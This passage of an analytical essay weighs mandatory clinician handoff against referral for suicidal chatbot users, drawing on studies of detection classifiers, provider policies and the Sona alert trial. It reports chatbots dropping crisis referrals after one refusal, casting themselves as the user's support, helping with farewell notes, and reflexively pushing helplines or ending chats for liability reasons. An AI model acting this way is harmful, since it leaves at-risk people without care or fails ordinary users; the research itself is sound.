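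Supporters of a mandatory handoff can reply that a disclosure does little good if nobody can act on it. Sophie Rottenberg's parents had surrounded her with support, as NPR (2026) reported, but they could not respond to what she had told only ChatGPT. Supporters add that patients still come to therapy even though therapists explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six replies to someone who is thinking about killing themselves and partly wants to do it. The favourite reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Requiring a live handover for everyone would therefore give some users the reply they least want.

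The researchers then took each participant's average rank for the three replies that kept the conversation going and subtracted the average rank for the three that offered resources or a handover. The score can range from −3 to +3, and a positive score favours resources or a handover. It averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. On average, the people at highest risk were close to indifferent rather than opposed. The score combines helpline numbers with human contact, so it can't show how this group felt about a clinician in particular.

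### How liability could make chatbots worse

Miers and Yeh object mainly to liability. They argue that a company can't prevent every suicide but may be sued over any conversation that someone later connects to a death, so its safest course is to recommend the 988 crisis line at any hint of distress or end the conversation. Some users find an unrequested helpline number shaming or frustrating, especially if they already know it. By contrast, Question, Persuade, Refer, a programme that trains laypeople to help suicidal people, puts trust and open conversation before the offer of help. Miers and Yeh want lawmakers to consider liability shields like Section 230, the American law that protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post.

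Their prediction can be partly tested because chatbot companies already face legal pressure. California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users since January 2026, and families have been suing OpenAI since 2025. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). Each conversation began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply in 99.7% of them. When the user refused, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82% of their replies. Referral has therefore become nearly automatic, but these chatbots were not ending conversations. The researchers tested the underlying models without the extra instructions and safety layers of consumer apps,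 so the apps may behave differently.

The essay's comparison with social media also weakens its proposal. Miers and Yeh complain that regulatory pressure leads the big platforms to heavily moderate or ban discussion of suicide. But those platforms already have Section 230's liability shield, which evidently does not guarantee open conversation.

Supporters of compulsory handover to a clinician would fix the incentive differently, by making the law clearer. A company that doesn't know what the law expects has reason to say as little as possible. If a law specified when to escalate, to what level and how quickly, and protected companies that complied, bringing in a clinician would become the legally safe choice. Utah's affirmative defence already works somewhat like this for companies that adopt its safety protocol. The law would also have to stop companies from avoiding the duty by refusing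 to discuss suicide.

### Detection creates health data

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, raises the privacy objection. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson writes that nearly a dozen states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal expressions and connect users to crisis resources. Several of these states require "evidence-based methods", but Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings.

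To find the few users at risk, a company must analyse everyone's conversations. If its software flags a user as possibly suicidal, the company has created health information that the user may never have stated explicitly. Washington's My Health My Data Act and similar laws restrict the use of such inferences, so one law can require a company to make an inference whose use another law restricts. Developers also need real clinical text to improve the detector, but removing the 18 kinds of identifier listed in the HIPAA privacy rule can remove context that the model needs. If they keep that context, the model may be able to re-identify patients. Where users can withdraw consent, the training data may lack the people the detector is meant to find.

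These drawbacks are real, but most of them also apply to referral. A chatbot can't refer Ruth at the right moment without inferring that she may be suicidal. The levels of escalation differ mainly in what the service must then do with that inference. For a referral, it can show a helpline and delete the flag, keeping only a count for the regulator. In a live handover, a counsellor could join without learning her name. For a clinician to contact her, the service must keep the flag with her name and telephone number, and the clinician will probably read some of what she wrote.

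Supporters can answer that clinics have always kept such records under duties of confidentiality. A counselling service that employs clinicians could do the same, but a general-purpose chatbot would have to collect contact details from hundreds of millions of people to telephone a small fraction of them. Hanson suggests that policymakers consider hybrid systems in which human reviewers examine cases the software may miss.

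### What the large providers do now

As of late 2026, the large providers rely mainly on referral. Some also alert a parent, a friend or the emergency services, but none of the arrangements below connects the user with a clinician who works for the provider.

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a banner displayed by a detection system separate from the language model. The banner offers helplines and a short safety plan, which the user can write anonymously in about five minutes on the website of Koko, a nonprofit. Anthropic sends no conversations to the helplines or Koko. If the user dismisses the banner, it does not reappear for about two hours. Suppose a user writes that she wishes she wouldn't wake up, dismisses the banner, and forty minutes later writes that she has a plan. The banner would apparently not return, so the model's own reply would have to direct her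 to help. Anthropic also has a protocol for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a report from another user, in which staff assess how specific and imminent the danger is.

In April, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced two tiers of response for Google's Gemini. If a conversation suggests that the user needs mental health information, Gemini shows a "Help is available" panel. If there are signs of a suicidal crisis, it shows a one-touch link for calling, texting or chatting with a hotline, which stays visible for the rest of the conversation. The user still has to press the link to contact the hotline.

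OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes referral to a national helpline as part of the model's trained behaviour, which makes referral dependable but not guaranteed. Adults can also set up Trusted Contact, which can alert a friend. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that someone already in crisis may struggle to set it up.

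OpenAI's alerts to parents did poorly in a test described in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, some lasting an hour. These conversations triggered no alerts. OpenAI said accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some test accounts had been linked for longer. Wider testing over several weeks produced four alerts. Two came before OpenAI launched its teen mode in August, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The two later alerts arrived within an hour. OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

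The same testers found that mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. Supporters of compulsory escalation can fairly cite this as evidence that fast human contact is possible. But those apps serve far fewer people than ChatGPT does, and the calls went to parents rather than clinicians.

Meta has gone furthest beyond referral. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced alerts to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. A person reviews every flagged chat first, and in ambiguous cases Meta alerts the parent. In July, the company was also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager using Meta AI appears to be at imminent risk. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide last year. An adult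 could then be shown a helpline number and next be visited by first responders, without speaking to a counsellor. The plan also weakens Miers and Yeh's case for anonymity, which relies on providers not calling the police.

### When the user says no

Referral works only if the user acts on it, and many chatbots stop recommending help when the user declines. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, the simulated user refused each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

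Persistence alone is a poor measure of care, since the four Claude models kept asking about safety after refusals but rarely mentioned outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies once she changed the subject. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support, which is the opposite of what Question, Persuade, Refer training teaches. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping her.

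Other tests found failures even at the first step. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at recognising distress but frequently failed to refer users. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen mode missed more than a quarter of the referrals that psychiatrists thought necessary. The near-perfect rate in Nepal and colleagues' tests is probably due partly to the tests' wording, which came from a clinical suicide scale and left little doubt.

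Advocates of referral can reply that these chatbots refer badly, and that a better one would ask Ruth why she said no. If she fears being taken to hospital, it could explain how a crisis line handles a call. If she doesn't want to be a burden, it could help her write a message to her sister. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives this some support. People whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis help had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). These are correlations in a small sample, and chatbots may suggest friends more often to people who mention having them.

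Supporters of requiring a clinician's involvement object that under a referral rule, the company's duty ends once Ruth declines the referral, however well the chatbot asks. They want a clinician to step in when she refuses.

### Matching the response to the danger

Under the graded position, a chatbot must pass a user to a human only when the risk is acute. Holly Wilcox comes close to this view when she says that people who intend to die must reach a trained human. Miers and Yeh also come close, conceding that traditional care and crisis lines are essential for some people in acute crisis. They speak well of a hybrid in which AI flags risk and trained people step in. Google and Meta already vary their responses with the apparent danger, and Nepal and colleagues consider it good practice to be more persistent after a more severe disclosure.

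A full graded rule for a counselling service might look like this (the details are invented):

| What Ruth reports | What the chatbot does | What the code guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A wish not to wake up | Asks directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, and offers to make a safety plan | The direct question and a visible helpline |
| Thoughts of killing herself last week, but none now, and no plan or intention | Makes a safety plan with her, suggests people she could tell, and asks again next time | The offer of a counsellor, which she may decline |
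| Thoughts of killing herself right now, or a plan or intention | Keeps talking with her until someone joins | A live handover |

The model is still constrained under this design. If Ruth's screen is an acute positive, the code requires a handover to a human clinician, and neither her objections nor a company's wish for longer sessions can change that. At lower risk levels, the code sets only a minimum response, and the model can adapt the rest to what Ruth has told it.

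A graded rule also saves clinicians' limited time for the users most at risk. Suppose 100 users report suicidal thoughts one night, 10 of them are at acute risk, and the clinicians can speak to 20. The clinicians will reach an average of two of the 10 at acute risk if they take people in order of arrival, and all 10 if they start with the most severe cases. But a supporter of compulsory escalation can accept that order and still insist that somebody call the other 80 over the next few days.

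Clinical protocols mostly support requiring a human clinician. On the ASQ, even a wish to be dead leads to a safety assessment by a trained clinician, and the level of danger only changes how soon that happens. Defenders of the graded rule can point out that the ASQ was designed for places with a clinician on site. They can also cite the Columbia screener, which suggests a referral to behavioural health care for less severe answers, though a chatbot can only recommend one.

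It is also difficult to sort people correctly, since Ruth may describe a wish not to wake up when she already has a plan. Current chatbots vary their responses only modestly with severity. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, chatbots kept recommending help for just 1.26 more refusals when users stated an intention to act than when they expressed a passive wish to be dead, whereas the most persistent chatbot continued for nearly ten more refusals than the least persistent. Severity mattered more after a change of subject, when the odds that a chatbot would return to the referral were about ten times higher for users who had stated an intention.

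It is also unclear whether the lower levels are safe to leave to software. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants whether a chatbot had ever normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. Two-thirds of those with active suicidal ideation reported at least one of these, as did 44% of those without it. The first figure supports bringing in people when the danger is greatest, but under a graded rule many in the second group would have only the chatbot.

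## Whether software can detect suicide risk reliably enough

Under a compulsory rule, Ruth reaches a clinician only if the software flags her as at risk. A graded rule also requires the software to judge how serious her danger is.

Most published tests examine how chatbots reply to suicidal messages, which is indirect evidence of whether they detect risk. A chatbot could detect that a user is in danger but give the wrong telephone number, or it could add a helpline to every reply without detecting anything.

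### Early tests of chatbots' replies

In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025), Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent 29 chatbots a fixed series of messages, based on the Columbia scale, that expressed gradually increasing suicide risk. None responded adequately. Fifteen met a relaxed standard for a marginal response, and the other 14 were inadequate. Common errors included giving no emergency contact details and misunderstanding the context. Pichowicz told the news service Science in Poland that a chatbot should state outright that it cannot help and that the user must seek professional help immediately.

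The chatbots scored poorly on crisis response, but this doesn't mean that all 29 failed to detect the risk. An app could recognise the danger and still fail because it didn't provide an emergency number. In Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, Piotrowski suggests that chatbots could identify risk quickly and redirect the person to a specialist.

McBain and colleagues (2025) examined whether chatbots adjust their answers to the level of risk in a question. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 suicide-related questions on five levels of risk, as PsyPost reported. The researchers then asked ChatGPT (the 4o mini model), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times and counted how often each chatbot answered directly. A review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, summarises the results.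 ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very high-risk ones, but they did not meaningfully distinguish between low, medium and high risk. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's, so the chatbots differed mainly in how cautious they were overall.

Those models are now out of date. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three versions of GPT-5 and Ash, Slingshot AI's wellness chatbot. The table gives the share of direct answers.

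| Clinicians' rating of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Medium risk | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High risk | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high risk | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 answered questions less often as the risk rose, which the older chatbots failed to do. GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones, so a newer version isn't necessarily better. Ash rarely answered any question directly, even the safest, so its lack of direct answers to high-risk questions shows caution more than an ability to tell the risk levels apart.

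A direct answer is sometimes right. In one of the medium-risk questions, someone reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, and a good chatbot would answer them. We can therefore learn little from the test about how many suicidal users a chatbot would recognise.

### Flagging risk without asking about it

The study by Bentley and colleagues provides better evidence because clinicians rated detection separately. It tested an early version of VERA-MH, an open-source safety test that Spring Health, a mental health company, helped to develop. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each took part in 30 simulated conversations. Three clinicians read each conversation and rated the chatbot on five dimensions: detecting possible risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation, and respecting the limits of AI.

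Clinicians recorded that the chatbot failed to flag risk in only 4 of 270 ratings (1.5%), but that it failed to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe in 144 (53.3%). Suppose Ruth writes that everyone would be better off without her. These chatbots would probably respond with concern, but about half the time they would not ask whether she is thinking of killing herself. Without her answer, a service can't tell a passive wish to be dead from a plan, and under a graded rule that difference determines whether she reaches a human.

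The study's best-known numbers measure agreement between raters. Bentley and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82) and 0.81 between an AI judge and the clinicians' consensus (0.75 to 0.87). It would be easy to misread 0.81 as the share of suicidal users that software detects. In fact it describes how closely an AI model and clinicians agree when they grade a chatbot's conduct. The AI judges also missed some serious failures. Depending on the model, they identified between 77% and 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put at high potential for harm.

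All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, which may have raised their agreement. The study also used only ten user profiles, none of them under 18.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the test from May 2026. It has 100 user profiles, ten of them with no suicide risk, and its developers ran it on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They warn against using the detection dimension alone to measure accuracy. The test considers only the text of the replies, so a chatbot gets no credit for showing a separate helpline banner or alerting a clinician.

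Spring Health has also tested its own product. Mathew's *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* reports a score of 76 out of 100, which rose to 82 after the company changed its protocols. The company says this is better than general-purpose chatbots but gives no figures for them. A single score from a company that helped write the test is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how many at-risk users the system missed.

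### Newer models and less obvious signs

Two other tests from 2026 suggest that chatbots now handle explicit statements fairly well but still struggle with hints. For one of them, Mpathic, a Seattle company, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long, and tried six leading models on them. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, while GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. GeekWire reported that evaluators found GPT-5.2 wasn't always proactive enough. Almost all the models had trouble with subtler signs of risk. AI companies pay Mpathic for advice on this problem, so it has an interest in finding that the problem persists.

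The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. The simulations covered 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some recommended support and completed the task in the same reply.

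If Ruth asks for help with a letter to her sister about who should have her belongings, she may be suicidal, making a will or writing a short story. This request is hard for a detector to classify because Ruth hasn't described any feelings. A follow-up question would help, but Bentley and colleagues found that chatbots often don't ask one.

Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt on its own website. A counselling service that builds on one of these models normally writes its own system prompt, so it wouldn't automatically get that correction. It would have to test detection again with each new model.

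### The classifier behind Sona's alerts

A service can use a separate classifier to decide which conversations need a clinician alert. Glasner and colleagues used one with Sona, the wellness chatbot in their study. Their classifier is a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, with fixed instructions. After each conversation ends, it reads the full transcript and raises an alert if it finds evidence of suicidal ideation, self-harm or imminent harm to others. This timing allows clinicians to contact the user afterwards, but a live handover would require detection during the conversation.

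Glasner and colleagues tested the classifier, unchanged, on part of CRADLE-Dialogue, a collection of conversations that four clinical experts had labelled independently. They cite *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) for this collection. *CRADLE Bench* covers seven kinds of crisis, including domestic violence and child abuse, and labels their timing, which matters because someone who was suicidal ten years ago may not need a call tonight.

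The classifier flagged all 58 conversations that contained ongoing active suicidal ideation, a sensitivity of 100% (95% interval 93.8% to 100%). It also flagged 2 of the 309 clear negatives, a specificity of 99.4% (97.7% to 99.8%).

The interval for sensitivity is wide because 58 is a small number. When a detector flags all *n* cases in a test, the lower end of this type of interval is

*n* ÷ (*n* + 1.96²).

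With *n* = 58, the lower end of the interval is 93.8%, so the classifier could miss about one case in sixteen. To raise the lower end to 99%, it would have to flag about 380 cases without missing one.

The specificity is inflated for a different reason, which is that the comparison left out ambiguous conversations, where a detector is most likely to go wrong. A conversation counted as a clear negative only if it contained neither a confirmed ongoing crisis nor any signal that the experts thought might justify an alert. The sensitivity figure similarly covers only conversations in which the experts agreed that active ideation was present.

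Suppose the researchers had added 100 ambiguous conversations and interviewed the people involved, and that 20 turned out to be suicidal and 80 did not. If the classifier flagged 12 of the 20 and 24 of the 80, its sensitivity would fall to 70 out of 78, or 90%, and its specificity to 363 out of 389, or 93%. (These figures are invented, but the classifier would be exactly the same.)

Clinicians also reviewed conversations from the study itself and found no active suicidal ideation that the classifier had missed. But the review covered only participants who had reported suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 or whose conversations had already triggered an alert. It excluded anyone who denied such thoughts on the questionnaire but hinted at them in a chat that the classifier did not flag. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the share of disclosures that the classifier missed.

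*aipsy-judge* (2026) compared versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 by having each look for signs of a crisis in 3,000 items. They disagreed on only 204, but Claude flagged 16.2% of the items, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. A service that chose Claude would therefore send its clinicians about 50% more cases than one that chose GPT-5. The models' agreement is also limited evidence of accuracy, because all three could miss the same veiled disclosure. A smaller detector from the same project, which runs entirely on a local machine, has a sensitivity of 92%.

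### False alerts among 100,000 users

If 100,000 people used a chatbot each week, 150 of them would show suicidal planning or intent at the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. The table applies the Sona classifier's results to these 100,000 people, first at the rates measured in the test and then at the lower ends of both intervals.

| | Rates in the test | Lower ends of the intervals |
|---|---|---|
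| People at risk whom the classifier flags | 150 | about 141 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 0 | about 9 |
| False alerts | about 650 | about 2,300 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 19% | 6% |

At 20 minutes per alert, clinicians would need roughly 265 hours a week in the better case and 810 in the worse one.

The calculation assumes the classifier recognises planning and intent as well as it recognised active ideation in the test. It also assumes one conversation per user per week. If each user had five conversations that week and the errors were independent, the test rates would produce about 3,200 false alerts, although some users would trigger more than one.

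The least realistic assumption is that all the other 99,850 users resemble the clear negatives. Some will have passive ideation, a past attempt or a dark sense of humour. If 2,000 users fell into this middle group and the classifier flagged 30% of them, that group alone would generate 600 alerts. Whether those alerts are false depends on the rule. An alert about someone who wishes to be dead but has no plan is false under a rule about intent, but correct under a rule that covers any suicidal ideation.

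If 5% of a counselling website's 100,000 users were at risk, about 89% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct at the rates measured in testing, and 68% at the lower ends of the intervals. False alerts are therefore a strong objection to having a clinician call every flagged ChatGPT user, but a much weaker one for a service whose users come for counselling. Missed cases would be the bigger worry there, since a 6.2% miss rate would leave 310 of the 5,000 people at risk without an alert.

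### What real conversations add

Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. Ash can respond to suicide risk by offering crisis resources in its reply, and a separate classifier can display them in a banner. The classifier flags messages broadly, and a language model then checks the flags to remove false alarms.

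An AI judge read every conversation four times. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged for possible suicide or self-harm risk but the classifier had not. They found no case of suicide risk in which the user had received no crisis resources, but they found three mentions of non-suicidal self-injury that had been missed. Those three were 0.38% of the conversations the judge had flagged, which implies a total of about 790.

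This is encouraging, particularly since the conversations were real. But no psychologist read the conversation if the judge and the classifier both missed a user, so Stamatis and colleagues call their failure rate a lower bound. In the December half, the judge also had to flag a conversation in three of its four readings, rather than one, before a psychologist saw it. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

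The audit also counted a case as a success if the classifier missed it but the chatbot offered a helpline. That is reasonable for a system that relies on referral, but some of these cases would be failures if the classifier's flag were the only way to summon a clinician.

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations is a poor way to find missed cases when they are rare. In the ChatGPT-like example, at the lower ends of the intervals, about one unflagged user in 10,500 would be at risk, so a psychologist who checked 1,000 of them would most likely find nobody at risk. On the counselling website, where the rate would be about one in 300, a sample of 1,000 would include about three at-risk users, and the psychologist could recognise only those whose words gave some sign of risk.

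### What remains hard to detect

Veiled disclosure is hard to detect, and it is also hard to simulate in a test. Bentley and colleagues instructed their simulated users to be guarded, moderately open or very open about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians who read the conversations gave openness ratings that matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. A good score on such a test may therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot would do with someone as guarded as the designers intended.

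Risk can also build up over several sessions through signs that are unremarkable alone. Sona's classifier receives summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but it cannot raise an alert without supporting evidence in the current one. Sona is instructed to ask about safety when indirect warning signs occur together, so it may not ask if Ruth reveals them weeks apart. VERA-MH would not reveal this weakness because it evaluates each conversation separately. A Mpathic co-founder told Axios that the quality of chatbots' advice also tends to decline as a conversation gets longer.

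Little evidence exists on how well chatbots detect suicide risk across languages and cultures. Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of chatbots and suicide and found no cross-cultural evaluation. VERA-MH is available only in English, and its user profiles mostly reflect people in the United States. Belli and colleagues advise against simply translating it by machine, because indirect references to suicide vary by culture. A detector that performs well in English could therefore miss a common euphemism in Korean or Polish, and an English-language test would not reveal the problem.

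Finally, some people with suicidal thoughts don't mention them. No analysis of Ruth's messages can reliably identify thoughts she leaves out, but a direct question gives her a chance to disclose them. In the second phase of the Sona study, the PHQ-9 triggered 234 alerts and conversations triggered 50. The comparison is rough, because every participant had to complete the questionnaire but nobody had to bring up suicide in a chat. Still, a service that waits for people to mention suicide would probably miss many who would disclose suicidal thoughts if asked.

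### How accurate clinicians are

Imperfect software can still be useful if clinicians also miss many cases. But the software's task is to recognise whether someone is thinking about suicide now, so clinicians' poor record at predicting suicide doesn't show how they would compare with it.

The study by Bentley and colleagues offers a small test of how well clinicians judge suicide risk. Clinicians read the simulated conversations and judged each user's risk as none, low, high or imminent. They matched the level the designers intended in 149 of 208 ratings (71.6%), and 53 of the 59 mismatches were too low. Some mismatches may have come from the simulation, because a language model told to play someone at high risk may not have conveyed that risk. The clinicians also had to judge from a transcript, whereas in practice they could have asked the user questions.

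Earlier studies compared chatbots directly with professionals. Elbarbary and colleagues describe one in which ChatGPT-4 estimated the probability of a suicide attempt about as well as professionals did but overestimated suicidal thoughts. In another study, about veterans, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. These models are old, and the veterans' study judged them against other clinicians' ratings, so a chatbot would have scored lower for being right where the clinicians were wrong.

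The ASQ is a more practical comparison because clinicians already rely on it. With its published sensitivity of 96.9% and specificity of 87.6%, it would find about 145 of the 150 people at risk in the example above and flag about 12,400 others. The Sona classifier appears far more precise, with 650 false alerts, or 2,300 in the worse case. But part of this advantage comes from excluding ambiguous conversations from its test, and many of the 12,400 others the ASQ would flag would have something worth discussing, such as a past attempt or passive ideation.

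Hospitals can accept this many false positives because the brief safety assessment that follows can establish that most patients are in no immediate danger. The same approach could make an imperfect detector workable for a chatbot. A flag could prompt the chatbot to ask Ruth directly, in fixed wording, whether she is having thoughts of killing herself, and her answer could help determine whether a clinician calls. That would remove many false alerts with little effort, but if answering no were enough to cancel the call, the system would miss anyone who is suicidal and denies it.

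## What happens when a clinician is alerted

Even when software correctly flags a user as at risk of suicide, a compulsory referral rule works only if someone sees the alert and calls, and the user answers. In the most complete published test of such a service, clinicians usually started calling within minutes, but most of the people they tried to contact never responded.

### How the Sona protocol works

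Glasner and colleagues ran the test with Sona, the wellness chatbot, in two groups of American adults. The researchers' affiliations include the clinical affairs department of Digital Therapeutics, Inc., apparently the company behind Sona, so the company was probably evaluating its own procedure. Because the study had no comparison group, it can show whether the procedure works in practice but not whether it prevents suicide attempts.

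Both groups came from Prolific and CloudResearch, websites for recruiting study participants. The first group, in April 2026, had 624 people, and the second, in July, had 650. Participants had to have a job or health insurance. Those in the second group also had to have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, because the researchers wanted enough people to mention suicide to Sona.

In both groups, a score of 1 or more on the last item of the PHQ-9 triggered an alert. In the second group, the classifier could also trigger one after a conversation.

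Suppose Ruth is in the second group. Before she fills in the questionnaire, the app warns her that someone from the clinical team may contact her if her answers raise concern. She reports that on several days she has thought she would be better off dead. A pop-up immediately tells her that a member of the team will be in touch and gives her the number of a crisis line. At the same time, an alert appears in the clinical team's channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The first clinician to respond marks it with an "eyes" emoji to show colleagues that she has taken the case.

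The clinician phones Ruth and takes her through the ASQ. If the result is positive, they go on to the brief safety assessment and any safety plan Ruth needs. If Ruth doesn't pick up, the clinician emails her a list of crisis services and tries up to three more calls over the next three days. The clinician can also ask Ruth the ASQ's questions by text, which was not possible with the first group. The system keeps prompting the clinician until she has recorded what happened.

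### Quick calls and few answers

All 365 alerts appeared in the channel, and clinicians documented the outcome of each. They first tried to contact people after an average of 11.2 minutes in the first group and 11.5 in the second. The longest recorded time was 58 minutes. The second average covers only 91 of that group's 284 alerts, because the researchers could not calculate a time for the rest.

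Far fewer people received an assessment.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the PHQ-9 | 624 | 650 |
| Triggered at least one alert | 81 | 172 |
| Responded to a clinician | 25 (31% of those alerted) | 73 (42%) |
| Completed the ASQ with a clinician | 22 (27%) | 53 (31%) |
| Acute positives | 0 | 1 |

The improvement from 31% to 42% is smaller than it looks. In the second group, a reply to a text or email counted as successful contact, even if the person never answered the ASQ's questions. Many people in that group also triggered several alerts, which gave clinicians more chances to reach them. Clinicians made contact for 98 of 284 alerts, or 35%.

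Text messages probably helped, since they accounted for 28 of those 98 contacts, compared with 58 by telephone. Email got almost no response. In the first group, clinicians emailed crisis resources to the 56 people who had not answered the telephone, and only two acknowledged them.

Glasner and colleagues don't know how many of the others were busy and how many were avoiding the call. They interviewed seven people whom clinicians had contacted. Most appreciated the contact but were surprised by it, including some who remembered the app's warning. One had felt uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who had called unexpectedly. Another suggested explaining on a separate page at sign-up, rather than in a line in the terms of service, that someone might call. These points are sensible, but they come from people who responded, and those who ignored four calls may have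 had quite different reasons for doing so.

Other research teams have reached more people. In a clinical trial described in *Suicide risk and REDCap*, staff tried up to three times after each alert and made contact after 38 of 55 (69%), 18 on the first attempt and 20 on the second or third. *Development and preliminary evaluation of a suicidal risk assessment protocol* describes another trial, in which staff completed assessments for 40 of 41 new alerts and the remaining person declined. Participants in those trials may have been more willing to talk because they already knew the research team, whereas Sona's participants had downloaded an app for an online study. A counselling service whose users have already spoken to a member of staff might therefore do better than Sona.

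### The one acute positive

Across both groups, 75 people completed the ASQ with a clinician, and one (1.3%) was an acute positive. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03% to 7.2%.

This person triggered an alert on the first questionnaire. Clinicians telephoned, emailed and texted but got no response. At the 30-day follow-up, the questionnaire triggered another alert. The person again did not answer the telephone but replied to text messages, and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. They declined a safety assessment and a safety plan. The clinician could not reach the person's emergency contact, so asked the county's crisis service for a welfare check, which carries its own risks. The crisis service arranged for police to visit. The person denied intending suicide, received information about local services and did not go to hospital. The crisis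 service followed up afterwards.

Nobody knows whether this person was already in acute danger at the first alert. The clinicians followed their protocol, but the person still went about a month without an assessment.

A stricter protocol could request a welfare check for everyone who doesn't respond, which would have meant 155 checks in the Sona study. If acute risk were as common among these people as among the 75 who completed the ASQ, about two of the checks would have found someone at acute risk. The real number could be much higher or lower, because people who avoid a clinician's call may differ from those who take it.

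Many people who didn't respond to clinicians kept talking to Sona. In the first group, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached had at least one more conversation with the chatbot, as did 55 of the 99 in the second. Together they had 990 conversations. Sona could therefore still reach these people when clinicians couldn't, though Glasner and colleagues point out that continued use doesn't mean they were safe. When Ruth next opened the app, for example, Sona could tell her who had been calling and ask whether she would prefer a text. Glasner and colleagues suggest testing such prompts.

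### Nights, weekends and long conversations

The average delay of 11 minutes does not include the time between a mention of suicide and the end of the conversation. Sona's classifier runs only after the conversation ends, so a mention five minutes into a 45-minute conversation is not checked for 40 minutes.

The average also depends on when clinicians were working. They covered weekdays from 8 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time for the first group, and 24 hours a day, five days a week, for the second. Sona scheduled the questionnaire for those hours, so only 3 of the second group's 234 questionnaire alerts (1.3%) came at a weekend. Conversational alerts could come at any time, and 8 of the 50 (16%) came at a weekend. Glasner and colleagues give no separate response time for these. The longest of the 91 recorded response times was 58 minutes, so they cannot include any alert that waited from Saturday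 until Monday.

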